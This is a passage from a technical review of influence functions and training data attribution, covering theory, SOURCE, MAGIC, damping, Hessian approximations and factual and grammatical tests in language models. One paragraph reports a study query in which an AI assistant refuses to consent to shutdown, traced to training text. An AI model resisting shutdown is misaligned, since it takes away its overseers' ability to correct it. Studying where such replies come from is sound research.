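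6. The set of local minima has a compact neighbourhood in which gradient flow, the continuous-time version of gradient descent, converges uniformly over its starting points to points in the set. The distance from the flow's current position to its end point, integrated over time, has a finite upper bound that holds for all starting points.

Under these conditions the response to extra weight converges, with probability 1, to the set of vectors

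$$-H^{+}\nabla L(z,\theta^*)+(\text{any component along the flat directions of }H),$$

where $H^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse, which inverts the nonzero eigenvalues and ignores the zero ones. The flat component depends on the history of the run and may never settle. For generalised linear models, such as logistic regression, it is zero throughout training.

The result is consistent with the exponential divergence that Schioppa and colleagues measured, because the third condition excludes such cases. For example, the theorem does not apply to the one-parameter hilltop, where the response grows without limit. Mlodozeniec and colleagues expect the response to diverge if training converges to a saddle point. The theorem also assumes infinitely long training with shrinking step sizes, so it does not cover a network that stops training early or keeps a constant learning rate.

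When the model fits the example perfectly, the gradient is zero, so the fourth condition holds automatically. The first term of the limit is then also zero, and the influence formula predicts no effect. The earlier difficulty with memorised examples, which also have no effect under the PBRF, therefore remains even when every condition of the theorem holds.

A second theorem replaces the training run with a Boltzmann distribution, in which parameters are more probable the lower their loss. Its conditions are:

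- the first three derivatives of every example's loss are bounded;
- the nonzero eigenvalues of the Hessian are uniformly bounded away from zero across the global minima;
- the removed example's loss is the same at every global minimum;
- the reweighted loss is Lebesgue integrable for all weights near zero;
- the training loss attains its minimum.

The fourth condition probably refers to the density, since a loss that rises away from its minimum has an infinite integral. As the temperature approaches zero, the distribution concentrates on the global minima. Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove that, for small enough weights, shifting each of these minima by the influence formula then brings the distribution closer to the one for the reweighted loss than any other smooth shift does. Closeness here means a small Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ.

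### Changes in the mean and in the spread

In a small network trained on the UCI Concrete dataset, the correlation between the predictions from the influence formula and those from the full recursion rose during training to about 90%. It was higher with smaller learning rates, which keep the run closer to gradient flow. The gradient of the model's output had only a tiny component along the Hessian's flat directions, so the part of the response that the formula omits hardly affected these predictions. The experiment confirms the theorem on one small problem, but it only compares the two estimates with each other and doesn't measure the accuracy of either.

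Mlodozeniec and colleagues also show that a training example can change the spread of outcomes without changing the average much. In a regression task with one input, removing one training point shifted the average prediction most, while removing its neighbour made predictions vary far more between runs. On MNIST, they used influence functions to choose images whose removal would reduce the variance of the output, and the variance fell when they retrained without those images.

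The data with the most influence on the mean differ from the data with the most influence on the variance. Mlodozeniec and colleagues retrained on random subsets and ranked the subsets by their effect on each. The top tenths of the two rankings shared only 8% of their members on Concrete and 11% on MNIST, about what chance would give. A third ranking used Wasserstein distance, the average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. Its top tenth shared 47% and 54% of its members, respectively, with the top tenth by mean. Of the methods they tested, only unrolled differentiation, which uses the full recursion, predicted the changes in variance well. K-FAC-type approximations often get the scale of the change badly wrong, an error that rank correlation does not detect, so the team rescaled EK-FAC to match the true Hessian on the training gradients.

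### SOURCE

Unrolled differentiation takes a lot of computation or memory because it needs information from every training step. Applying the recursion forwards takes little memory, but it must be repeated for each example or group that a user might remove. Working backwards from one query gives the scores of all the training examples at once, but a simple implementation stores the parameters at every step. As of 2024, the largest model for which researchers had done this exactly had about 300,000 parameters.

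Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, reduce the cost with a method called SOURCE. It divides training into a few segments and treats the average gradient and Hessian as constant within each one. For a segment of $K$ steps with an average learning rate $\eta$, the recursion then has a simple solution. Along a direction of curvature $\sigma$, the segment multiplies the example's gradient by

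$$\frac{1-e^{-\eta K\sigma}}{\sigma}.$$

This is close to $1/\sigma$ where the curvature is high and close to $\eta K$ where it is low. Each later segment multiplies the result by $e^{-\eta K\sigma}$. In the one-parameter model with a curvature of 1, the expression gives 0.63 after 10 steps and 0.99 after 50, while the exact responses have magnitudes of 0.65 and 0.99.

The expression behaves much like $1/(\sigma+\lambda)$ with $\lambda=1/(\eta K)$, which is the factor in a damped influence function. Bae and colleagues therefore describe influence functions as approximately the one-segment case of SOURCE. Damping then represents the limited amount of training, a meaning it lacks in the classical derivation, where users must tune it by hand. For example, 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.1 correspond to a damping of 0.1.

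In practice, SOURCE uses EK-FAC, so its curvature estimates are never negative. This avoids numerical problems, but SOURCE cannot represent the hilltop case. Without negative curvature, the response after 50 steps in the one-parameter model can be at most 5 in size, while the exact response on the hilltop is 20.9.

SOURCE multiplies the computation of EK-FAC influence functions by the number of checkpoints it uses, which was six in the experiments. A variant that averages the parameters within each segment multiplies it by the number of segments, which was three. The models ranged from an MLP with 560,000 parameters to GPT-2 with 120 million. With scores averaged over ten models, SOURCE had the highest linear datamodeling score (LDS) on every task except CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-9. When the test removed a single example instead of a large group, the correlation dropped sharply for every method.

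SOURCE's advantage was clearest where the classical assumptions fail. Bae and colleagues trained networks for only three passes over Concrete and FashionMNIST data with corrupted labels or targets. SOURCE did best, and influence functions did worse than TracIn, although they had done better than TracIn on fully trained models. In another test, they trained networks on one dataset and then a second, and attributed the final model's behaviour to the first. Influence functions cannot separate the two stages, so the datasets had to be merged for that comparison. SOURCE again did well, and even its single-model scores usually beat the other methods' averages over ten models.

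In a further test on four image and text tasks, models were retrained without the examples that each method ranked as most helpful to a correct prediction. Removing SOURCE's choices flipped more predictions than removing the same number chosen by the other methods, even on CIFAR-10, where SOURCE did not have the best LDS.

### MAGIC

*MAGIC* calculates the derivative exactly. It works backwards through every training update, reloading or recomputing the optimiser's state, so memory grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. For a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, attributing one query takes 3 to 5 times as much computation as training the model, or about 15 minutes on one A100 GPU. TRAK and EK-FAC take 20 to 100 times longer for a single query, but their running time barely rises with more queries, while MAGIC's rises in proportion. MAGIC therefore stops being faster somewhere between 20 and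 100 queries.

The correlation was 0.96 for the ResNet-9, and the paper also reports results for Gemma-2B, a language model with two billion parameters. The model was adapted to instructions by training a small set of added weights on around 300,000 examples. When random 1% subsets of these examples were removed, MAGIC's predictions of the test loss had an LDS of 0.97, while those of TRAK and EK-FAC were no better than guesses. MAGIC also got the size of the changes right, whereas the other methods' predictions were of the wrong order of magnitude. The experiment covers only the adaptation, so the examples from Gemma's original training have no scores.

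Accuracy declined as the test removed more data, up to 20%. The derivative is exact, but the prediction is still a linear extrapolation from the full dataset. For example, consider a parameter that starts at 0 and is trained on a single example with the loss $\tfrac12(\theta-1)^2$ and a learning rate of 0.1. After 10 steps it reaches 0.65, and the exact derivative predicts that removing the example would lower it by 0.39. After 50 steps it reaches 0.99, and the predicted drop is only 0.03. Without the example the parameter would have stayed at 0, so the true drops are 0.65 and 0.99. Following training exactly therefore still underestimates the effect of removing well-memorised examples, and longer training makes the error worse.

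The method also requires smooth training, in which doubling a small change in an example's weight roughly doubles the effect. Many standard training procedures are not smooth, so the experiments used modified ones. For Gemma, the paper added a small constant under the square root in Adam's update to keep the derivative from becoming extremely large. Another remedy is to train normally for a few hundred steps and treat the result as the starting point, but this excludes the data in those steps from the attribution.

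MAGIC's accuracy applies to one training run with fixed initial parameters and a fixed data order. A method that perfectly predicted the average effect over seeds could still score badly on this test, because it evaluates predictions for a single model.

### A validation on language models

*MathaMAGICal* tested MAGIC on GPT-2-style models with 86 million and 152 million parameters, trained from scratch. Half of the training text came from the web and half was synthetic arithmetic in four formats: worked examples, isolated facts, verbal procedures and code. The models learned to solve problems by multiplying and then adding. The queries were 200 problems that required adding first, an order that never appeared in training.

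Over the full run of 30,518 steps at 86 million parameters, the backward derivative grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step. This growth is exponential, as in the hilltop example, and compounds to a factor of at least $10^{52}$ over the run. That is far above the single-precision limit of about $3\times10^{38}$, and 44.7% of the scores came out infinite or undefined. Clipping the derivative kept the scores finite, but the LDS was about 0.2, with an uncertainty of about ±0.3, based on only 12 subsets for each of two seeds.

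Windows of 100 steps at 152 million parameters gave median LDS values of 0.99 before the skill appeared, 0.86 as it appeared, and 0.99 at two later points. At 86 million parameters, the result depended heavily on the settings:

| Setting in the 86-million-parameter windows | LDS |
|---|---|
| 100 steps, 256 text blocks per step | 0.57 to 0.94 |
| 200 steps, 256 blocks per step | 0.28 |
| 400 steps, 256 blocks per step | −0.08 |
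| 64 blocks per step | 0.08 |
| 100 steps, 128 blocks per step | 0.85 |
| 512 blocks per step | 0.97 to 0.99 |
| Muon, a different optimiser | 0.84 |

The number of steps and the batch size changed together in much of this grid, so their separate effects are unclear. For example, the windows with 512 blocks lasted only 25 steps.

The constant under Adam's square root had a sharper effect. Without it, the scores were not finite. At $10^{-6}$, the LDS was 0.96. At $10^{-4}$ or more, the model solved none of the 200 problems, compared with 189 under ordinary training, so there was no skill to attribute. No value in the sweep gave both a working model and stable scores for the full run. The scores' validity therefore depends on the training recipe, and a developer would need to recheck it after changing the optimiser, batch size or window length.

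These results help to explain the fading that Schioppa and colleagues saw. On six windows where MAGIC reached an LDS of 0.57 to 0.99, the dot product of gradients at the starting checkpoint scored between −0.08 and 0.21. Scores from a single checkpoint can therefore fail even when the response is still close to linear. But MAGIC's exact derivative also failed at 400 steps, which supports the claim that linear prediction itself works only over a limited range.

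The study also tested how much a change of seed matters when the scores are known to be good. Rankings of individual text blocks from runs with different seeds had correlations of only 0.00 to 0.08, and changing the batch size, optimiser or damping gave similar correlations, from −0.01 to 0.09. Since MAGIC's scores predicted retraining within such windows, most of this disagreement probably reflects real differences between the runs.

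The formats behaved more consistently. Worked examples and isolated facts were overrepresented by a factor of 2.1 to 2.6 among the most helpful 5% of blocks, and by about as much among the most harmful 5%. This pattern recurred across runs. Their average scores were close to zero, so the pattern reflects how strongly blocks of a format move the loss in either direction.

To measure the net benefit, the study deleted each format in turn and trained for eight passes over the remaining data, with three seeds. When random blocks were removed instead, the model solved 148 of the 200 problems on average. It solved none without worked examples, 126 without isolated facts, 139 without code and 144 without verbal procedures. The larger a format's share of the most helpful blocks, the more problems the model lost when that format was removed. With four formats, the two rankings would match by chance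 one time in 24, and worked examples had the advantage of sharing the test problems' format.

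## Changing the input, the model or the settings

An influence score depends on the query, the trained model and settings such as the damping. Several studies vary one of these while keeping the training data fixed, and record how the ranking of training examples changes. Some of these variations could happen to any user by accident, while others require someone who wants the ranking to be wrong.

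### Slightly altered queries

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, altered photographs too slightly for a person to notice and compared the influence scores before and after. They retrained only the last layer of an image network pretrained on ImageNet, using 1,000 photographs, to tell roses from sunflowers. The network's validation accuracy was 97.5%. In each of 200 test photographs, they changed the pixels by up to 8 units on the usual 0-to-255 scale, choosing the changes to lower the scores of the three most influential training images.

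After the change, on average, only two of the original top five training images stayed in the top five, and the influence scores before and after were essentially uncorrelated. For one photograph of a sunflower, the most influential images went from other sunflowers and yellow petals to pink and red roses, although the network became more confident that the photograph showed a sunflower.

The scores change only through the query's gradient, because the rest of the formula, $H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\theta^*)$, does not involve the query. When only the last layer is trained, the query's gradient is the prediction error multiplied by the features that the frozen layers compute. A change in the error rescales every score equally, so only a change in the features can reorder the training images. The prediction depends on a single weighted sum of the features, which can stay the same while the features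 change a lot. This fits another of the study's findings, that the pixel changes that most affect the scores are nearly perpendicular to those that most affect the prediction.

Ghorbani and colleagues expect the sensitivity to grow with the number of inputs. Their argument uses a model with output $g(w^\top x)$, where $w$ is a list of weights and $g$ is a curved function. If the input changes by $\delta$, they calculate that every component of the query's gradient changes by the relative amount

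$$\frac{w^\top\delta\; g''(w^\top x)}{g'(w^\top x)}.$$

If each input moves by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, $w^\top\delta$ equals $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights. For a weight vector of length 1 with $d$ equal entries, that is $\epsilon\sqrt d$, or $10\epsilon$ for 100 inputs and $100\epsilon$ for 10,000. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel, so the size of $w^\top\delta$ stays at about $\epsilon$ for any number of inputs.

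This derivation is incomplete because a relative change that is the same for every component multiplies all the scores by one factor, which cannot change their order. The derivation leaves out that the gradient is also proportional to the input itself, so the change adds a term $\delta\, g'(w^\top x)$. That term shifts each training example's score by a different amount, and the largest possible shift also grows with the number of inputs, so the conclusion still holds.

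Removing a training image may affect the predictions for the original and altered photographs differently, so the experiment does not show that the scores were wrong. Ghorbani and colleagues make the same point about explanation methods in general and attribute the fragility to the network. They did not check by retraining, but training only the last layer gives a convex loss, for which influence functions are usually accurate, so much of the reordering probably reflects real changes in influence.

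Deliberately chosen perturbations matter only if someone wants to mislead the user. Random noise is closer to the changes that occur in ordinary use, such as saving an image in a different format. Random changes of about 10 units lowered the rank correlation to 0.8 on average, which is enough to reorder examples with similar scores.

### Damping

Every user has to choose a damping value or accept a default, and the choice can change which example ranks highest. With damping $\lambda$, a direction with curvature $\sigma$ has weight $1/(\sigma+\lambda)$.

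Suppose a model has just two directions, with curvatures of 1 and 0.001, and the query's gradient is 1 along each. Training example A has a gradient of 100 along the sharply curved direction and none along the flat one. Example B has a gradient of 0.5 along the flat direction only. The scores, without the factor $1/n$, are:

| | Damping 0.001 | Damping 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of the direction with curvature 1 | 0.999 | 0.990 |
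| Weight of the direction with curvature 0.001 | 500 | 91 |
| Score of A | 99.9 | 99.0 |
| Score of B | 250 | 45 |

Example B is more influential than example A at one setting and less influential at the other, although the model, data and query are the same.

Published damping values can differ by a factor of ten billion. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) uses 0.01 with EK-FAC and tests values from 0.005 to 0.1. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) uses $10^{-12}$ with EK-FAC. A direction with no curvature would have a weight of 100 with damping of 0.01 and a trillion with damping of $10^{-12}$.

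In *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025) varied the settings of influence functions, TracIn, TRAK and LoGRA. They tested the methods on a small network trained on MNIST, a ResNet-9 on two classes of CIFAR-10, and GPT-2 on Wikipedia text, and judged each setting by the linear datamodeling score (LDS), using 50 retrained models. Raising the damping from 0.0001 to 0.01 tripled the LDS of influence functions computed with conjugate gradient. The best settings for one model and dataset often did badly on another.

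The best value for one setting can also depend on another. TRAK compresses each gradient to a shorter list of numbers, and its LDS had fallen when the lists were longer, even though longer lists keep more information. Wang and colleagues found that longer lists needed more damping, and with enough of it they gave better scores than short ones. A comparison between methods can therefore reflect how well the researchers tuned each one.

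Tuning the damping $\lambda$ is difficult because measuring the LDS requires retraining. Wang and colleagues propose a substitute that uses only the trained model. Each direction of curvature $\sigma$ has weight $1/(\sigma+\lambda)$. For each query, the substitute amounts to the average of these weights over the directions that the query's gradient uses, divided by their root mean square. This ratio is 1 if all the weights are equal and near 0 if a few flat directions dominate. They choose the damping that brings the average ratio across queries closest to 0.5.

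In six settings, including a music-generating transformer, this choice of damping usually performed close to the best value and much better than no damping. Setting the damping at a fixed percentile of the eigenvalues worked in only some settings. The threshold of 0.5 is based on experiments, because the theory gives a condition with two sides, one of which requires retraining. The method also tunes the damping to predict the effect of removing large random groups of training examples, which may not give the best damping for finding a few responsible examples.

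### Better approximations of the Hessian

Since neural networks violate the formula's assumptions, a more exact Hessian may not give better scores. Hong and colleagues tested this on networks small enough for them to invert the full Hessian. They trained fully connected networks on 1,617 8-by-8-pixel images of handwritten digits and retrained 5,000 networks per setting to measure the LDS.

The full Hessian gave the best scores, with the Gauss-Newton Hessian equal or slightly behind. Next came a version that ignores interactions between layers, then EK-FAC, then K-FAC. Each step adds an approximation. For networks with eight hidden layers, the table shows each step's share of the total curvature error and of the total loss in LDS.

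| Approximation added | Error, 10 epochs | LDS loss, 10 epochs | Error, 1,000 epochs | LDS loss, 1,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gauss-Newton Hessian | 3.5% | 71.6% | 0.04% | 5.2% |
| No interactions between layers | 6.7% | 13.1% | 8.3% | 47.0% |
| EK-FAC | 29.6% | −2.3% | 50.7% | 8.7% |
| K-FAC | 60.2% | 17.6% | 41.0% | 39.2% |

A small error in the matrix can cause most of the loss in accuracy, measured here by the linear datamodeling score (LDS). After 10 epochs (passes through the training data), the switch to the Gauss-Newton Hessian caused 3.5% of the error but 71.6% of the lost LDS. After 1,000 epochs it hardly mattered, as expected once a model fits its training examples. The abstract attributes most of the error and lost accuracy to K-FAC's inaccurate eigenvalues, but that step accounted for at most 46% of the lost LDS in any setting.

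The LDS also fell with depth for every method, including the one that inverted the full Hessian. This supports Basu and colleagues' finding that influence functions do worse in deeper networks, and shows that an approximate solver is not the only cause.

The study used tiny networks and did not cover convolutional networks or transformers. Hong and colleagues also avoided damping by discarding every direction with an absolute curvature below 0.0001. A direction with curvature 0.00011 therefore has a weight of about 9,000, while one with 0.00009 has a weight of zero. The study did not test how much the results depend on that cutoff.

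*Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* extends the finding to larger models. Its method starts from the EK-FAC solution and refines it with a few hundred LiSSA-like steps, so that it approaches the damped Gauss-Newton solution. For a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, with scores averaged over several seeds, this raised the LDS from 0.25 to 0.6. Both methods used the same damping, so the gain came from the more accurate solution. EK-FAC makes extra simplifications for convolutional layers, which probably explains the large gain.

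Stopping LiSSA early, after $J$ steps of size $\alpha$, adds roughly $1/(\alpha J)$ to the damping, or 0.1 for 1,000 steps of size 0.01. If the user sets the damping to 0.001, a direction with curvature 0.001 then gets a weight of about 10 instead of 500.

Those flat directions are useful, because the LDS on MNIST and FashionMNIST fell substantially when the study kept only the directions of high curvature. The flat directions probably also cause much of the instability that K and Søgaard found, so heavy damping may remove information along with noise. Averaging over seeds may be a better way to remove the noise and keep the information, since it helped the refined solution more than it helped EK-FAC.

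In language models, Sindlinger and colleagues also found K-FAC more consistent than plain gradient similarity, but they mention earlier work in which EK-FAC and the plain product of gradients often match.

### The checkpoint

Users can calculate scores from any saved checkpoint, and Wang and colleagues found that, for most methods, the choice of checkpoint was among the settings that affected results most. The checkpoint after five epochs gave the best LDS on MNIST but did badly for the ResNet-9. Further training sometimes made the scores worse, and the researchers could not explain why.

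Ye, Wu and colleagues (*Towards Robust Influence Functions with Flat Validation Minima*, 2025) connect the quality of the scores to the shape of the loss around the checkpoint. They ranked training images by estimated harm to performance on a clean validation set, using versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in which human annotators had mislabelled many images. They then measured how often a mislabelled image ranked as more harmful than a correctly labelled one (50% by chance). During training, this figure rose and fell with the model's accuracy on the validation set.

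On the noisiest CIFAR-10 labels, influence functions computed with LiSSA scored 65.8%. Using the best checkpoint, chosen in hindsight, raised the score to 79.0%. On CIFAR-100, the chosen checkpoint lowered the score from 57.5% to 54.0% but improved a related measure.

Ye and colleagues blame the last step of the formula, which extrapolates the validation loss linearly. In a sharp minimum the loss curves steeply, so the extrapolation is wrong even if the estimated parameter change is exact. They tune the model on the validation set with a method designed to find flat minima, and replace the linear term with a quadratic one. These changes raised the figure on the noisiest CIFAR-10 labels to 96.5%.

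Flatness contributed little to that result, since tuning on the validation set without seeking a flat minimum gave 95.9%. The quadratic term mattered far more, because the same flat model scored only 41.5% with the ordinary linear formula, which is worse than chance. Flatness helped more when the task was to guess the correct label, raising accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 58.1% to 70.6%.

The method detects mislabelled images well if a clean validation set is available, but this does not test leave-one-out accuracy. The new score for the whole validation set is always positive, so it cannot show whether removing an example would help or harm. The score also describes a model that has since trained on clean data, so it does not explain the original model's predictions.

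The small gradients of memorised examples could also explain the decline. Hong and colleagues found that, with clean labels, the LDS rose with training and then levelled off, so a late checkpoint is not always bad.

### Models altered on purpose

*Influence Attributions can be Systematically Altered by Model Manipulation* (Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri, 2026) shows that a dishonest owner who trains the model and reports the influence scores can move chosen training examples up the ranking by making small changes to the model, without changing the data or the formula. The owner has a motive if, for example, payments to data suppliers depend on influence.

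An earlier version, *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated* (2024), measures the effect for linear classifiers on features from a pretrained image network. A randomly chosen training image reached first place in 64% to 88% of attempts, depending on the dataset, while test accuracy fell by at most 3 percentage points. With no limit on the loss of accuracy, the success rate was 85% to 94%. Images with very high or very low scores were the easiest to move. Yadav and colleagues prove that the owner cannot always succeed, because for some datasets no logistic regression would rank a particular example near the top.

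They also studied a method that uses influence scores to reweight training data so that the next model treats groups of people more equally. Altering the scores changed the gap between groups by up to 16%, while the next model's accuracy stayed similar.

These results concern only adversarial use, so they don't affect a developer who scores an honestly trained model. Yadav and colleagues describe them as separate from the debate over approximation error. They suggest that an auditor could check whether the model is at a minimum of its training loss. That check suits logistic regression but would work poorly for neural networks, because honest developers also stop training before reaching a minimum.

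### Guaranteed ranges

Li, Li and Chen (2025), in *Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution*, replace each score with a range, which is the original score plus or minus $\epsilon$ times a sensitivity constant. The range should contain every score the method would give if the training distribution shifted by no more than a chosen Wasserstein distance $\epsilon$. If the ranges of two training examples do not overlap, their order is certified, meaning that no shift of that size can reverse it.

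For convex models, the ranges apply to ordinary influence functions. They also contain the leave-one-out effect if $\epsilon$ is large enough to cover the removal of one example and small enough that terms in $\epsilon^2$ can be ignored. Both conditions are easier to meet with more data, because removing one of $n$ examples shifts the distribution by at most $1/n$ of the greatest distance between two data points.

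For neural networks, the ranges apply to TRAK scores, which rely on a linear approximation of the network around its trained parameters. The main experiment took a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet and trained only its last layer on CIFAR-10. That layer has 5,130 parameters and a convex loss, so the result does not cover networks in which all layers are trained.

With ordinary distance between gradients, the method certified none of the orderings. The sensitivity constant was very large because the inverse matrix magnifies changes along directions in which the gradients hardly vary, much as weak damping does. Li, Li and Chen then used a distance that counts steps along those directions as long. This reduced the constant by a factor of 76, and the method certified 68.7% of the orderings.

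The two percentages are not directly comparable, because $\epsilon$ has a different meaning under each distance. The new distance may still be the more sensible choice, but part of the improvement comes from a weaker guarantee, since the new distance excludes many of the shifts that made the old ranges wide.

The guarantee is relevant to ordinary use because training data often differ slightly from one collection to the next. It does not cover altered queries, a dishonest owner or a new random seed in a fully trained network. It is also weakest for examples with high self-influence, where users may need it most, because the width of a range grows with the square root of the example's self-influence. When Li, Li and Chen corrupted 10% of the labels, the mislabelled images had on average 5.12 times the self-influence of the others, so their ranges would be roughly twice as wide.

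## Controlled tests in language models

Checking influence scores by retraining a large language model without one document is impractical. Pretraining, the long first stage in which the model learns to predict text, is so expensive that developers rarely repeat it. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) trained an eight-billion-parameter model on 365 million passages of web text for *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*. Measuring the leave-one-out effect of every passage would take another 365 million training runs, and most of the effects would probably be far smaller than the variation caused by random seeds.

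Researchers therefore test the scores in other ways. They take one more training step on a high-scoring document, check whether the high-scoring documents are relevant to the query, or remove a whole category of text and retrain a small model. For larger models, they can also repeat just the fine-tuning, a shorter second stage of training on a much smaller dataset, and compare the results of removing, reweighting or rewriting the examples that the scores select.

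Chang and colleagues call the one-step test a tail-patch. They train the finished model for a single step on one highly ranked passage and measure the change in the probability of the answer, then average this change over the top ten passages for each query. The test measures the effect of seeing a passage again, which can differ a lot from the effect of never having seen it. Like the PBRF, it can show almost no effect for text the model has already memorised. Li and colleagues also found that, for logistic regression, one-step effects can rank examples quite differently from removal effects.

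### What influential text looks like

Grosse and colleagues were the first to compute influence scores for language models this large, using four models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. After checking EK-FAC against the PBRF, they read the training sequences with the highest scores for a range of queries.

One query was a reply in which an AI assistant refuses to consent to being shut down. For the smallest model, the 20 most influential sequences all shared short strings of text with the reply, such as "continue" and "existing", but had little or no connection with its meaning. One of them was about Anglican bishops after the American Revolution. For the largest model, the most influential sequences shared few words with the reply but had a similar theme. In the top sequence, a spaceship's computer pleads with the crew to stay, and in the second, a man struggles to survive in a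 desert. Grosse and colleagues found the same shift towards more abstract connections in mathematics, programming and text in other languages.

Later papers do not always describe this result accurately. In their related-work section, Sindlinger and colleagues summarise it as evidence that surface features rather than meaning drive the scores. This is fair for the 810-million-parameter model but not for the 52-billion-parameter one. Elsewhere in the paper, they cite Grosse and colleagues for the finding that influence becomes more abstract with scale.

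The scores remained sensitive to word order. A training sequence had a significant score only if the phrases related to the prompt came before the phrases related to the completion. For the prompt "The first President of the United States was", a text that mentions the office and then George Washington can score highly, but a text that gives the name first should score close to zero.

Grosse and colleagues also estimated how many sequences contribute to a reply. On their scale, a score of 1 means that adding a copy of the sequence to the training set would multiply the probability of the whole reply by about 2.7. Scores above 0.1 were rare, and none of the eight queries they plotted had a score above 1. They concluded that the model had learned these replies from many sequences, although a small share of the sequences accounted for much of the positive influence. In the model with 22 billion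 parameters, the top 1% accounted for between 12% and 52% of it.

That conclusion depends on the scores being right about memorised text, where influence functions are weakest. The method also covered only part of each network and a fraction of the training corpus. Many of the replies came from a larger, fine-tuned assistant, but the scores came from smaller models that had only been pretrained. Grosse and colleagues did not retrain the large models without the sequences, so the sequences with high scores may not be what caused the replies.

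### Finding the text that states a fact

Facts offer a more objective test, because researchers can often identify which documents state them. Chang and colleagues used 5,415 facts, such as the country where Carleton College is located. They searched 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences, with an average of 2.5 sentences stating each fact.

The TrackStar method adjusts each gradient for the typical size of its components, compresses it, applies an inverse curvature matrix and scales the result to unit length. It estimates the curvature partly from the queries, which reduces the weight of features that all the queries share, such as the wording of the question. The baseline for comparison was BM25, a standard keyword search that ranks texts by the words they share with the query, giving rare words more weight.

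TrackStar retrieved more of the sentences that state the facts than earlier gradient methods did, but BM25 retrieved more still. In the tail-patch test, which measures how much one training step on the retrieved passages raises the probability of the answer, TrackStar's passages raised it most. TrackStar may have an advantage in this test because its adjustment for component size resembles what the optimiser does in a training step.

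A good result on a small candidate set may not hold in a search of a whole corpus. Chang and colleagues repeated an earlier test of TRAK in which each query had only 300 distractors. Its mean reciprocal rank, the average of one divided by the rank of the first correct sentence, was 0.401, roughly what a typical rank of two or three would give. With all 19.6 million sentences, it fell to 0.001. They attribute most of the drop to TRAK's choice of model output and its lack of unit scaling, so the drop does not apply to every gradient method.

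The model was trained on web text, so some of the Wikipedia sentences may not have been in its training data, and those cannot have caused an answer. Chang and colleagues therefore also searched the web text, using another language model to judge whether each passage supported the fact. When they checked 200 of these judgements by hand, 13% of the passages marked as supporting a fact did not support it, and 11% of those marked as not supporting it did support it.

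Sindlinger and colleagues describe two studies by other groups that had similar trouble finding factual text. In 2022, Akyürek and colleagues fine-tuned a model on facts it did not know and found that BM25 located them better than TracIn did. In 2025, Ruis and colleagues computed EK-FAC scores for models with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, and documents that supported the fact were among the 500 highest-scoring in only 30% to 55% of cases. Ruis and colleagues searched a small part of the pretraining corpus, as Chang and colleagues point out, so some of the supporting documents may have been missing from it.

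These results are evidence against influence scores only if the documents that state a fact are the ones that caused the answer. A model may complete "Carleton College is located in the following country" with "USA" because the name sounds American and "USA" is a common answer to such questions. Chang and colleagues found that many of the highest-scoring passages state the fact, while others only reinforce a type of relation, a common entity or a name. A fact may also appear in so many documents that no single one matters. And if the scores are right about word order, a document that gives the answer before the subject would do little to help the model complete a prompt that gives the subject first.

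BM25 does well at this task because a document that states a fact nearly always contains the fact's words. It doesn't use the model, so it would return the same documents for a model that had never learned the fact.

Chang and colleagues found that as models grew and trained on more text, the influential passages overlapped more with the passages that state the fact. This may be because larger models rely less on guesses based on names and common answers.

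This defence of influence scores could excuse almost any failure. If every passage that looks irrelevant might be indirect support, a retrieval test can never show that the scores are wrong. A fairer test needs separate evidence of which text caused the answer.

### Removing a property from the corpus

In November 2026, Sindlinger and colleagues published a test that obtains this evidence by retraining. They chose properties that a model should learn from specific sentences, such as the use of reflexive pronouns, and tested each property in three steps:

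1. They removed every training sentence that they could identify as having the property.
2. They trained one model on the full corpus and another on the filtered corpus. They kept only the queries that the first model got right and the second got wrong.
3. They scored the training sentences for those queries with the full model, and counted how many of the ten highest-scoring sentences came from the removed set.

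Each grammatical query is a pair of sentences that differ only in the property being tested, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". The model gets the query right if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so random guessing is right half the time. The other three properties involve quantifiers, questions and negative polarity items. Only some quantifiers can follow "there" ("There are few cars" but not "There are all cars"). Some questions must keep a noun next to its question word ("Which girls ran?" but not "Which ran girls?"), which linguists call a wh-island effect. Negative polarity items are words such as "anymore" that usually need a negation ("I'm not playing anymore" but not "I'm playing anymore").

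A training sentence can score highly because it shares something irrelevant with the query, such as the word "boy". To cancel this, Sindlinger and colleagues rank sentences by a contrast score, the influence on the correct sentence $s^+$ minus the influence on the incorrect one $s^-$:

$$\Delta\mathcal{I}(z)=\mathcal{I}(z,s^+)-\mathcal{I}(z,s^-).$$

Suppose a training sentence about injured boys scores 0.50 on the correct sentence and 0.48 on the incorrect one, while a training sentence containing "himself" scores 0.20 and 0.05. The first has the higher ordinary score, but its contrast is only 0.02, compared with 0.15 for the second.

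The models used the architecture of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, and were trained on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from a collection of public-domain and openly licensed documents. They had 125 million parameters, or 356 million for the largest corpus. The tested approximations of the influence function were TrackStar, K-FAC and GradSim, which leaves out the Hessian. The table shows the results for the models trained on 5.6 billion tokens. Its last three columns give the average share of the top ten sentences that came from the removed set.

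| Property | Accuracy, full corpus | Accuracy after removal | Queries kept | GradSim | TrackStar | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "There" with quantifiers | 98.1% | 91.3% | 69 | 76.7% | 77.8% | 85.5% |
| Negative polarity items | 86.0% | 54.0% | 33 | 34.5% | 45.2% | 50.9% |
| Wh-islands | 58.7% | 44.5% | 191 | 37.1% | 15.4% | 50.4% |
| Reflexives | 75.0% | 49.9% | 354 | 11.9% | 20.1% | 30.3% |

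K-FAC was the best of the three on every grammatical property, further evidence that curvature matters. But the results varied widely between properties. Removing the sentences with reflexives reduced the model to chance performance, so those sentences clearly mattered, yet on average they made up only three of the ten highest-ranked sentences.

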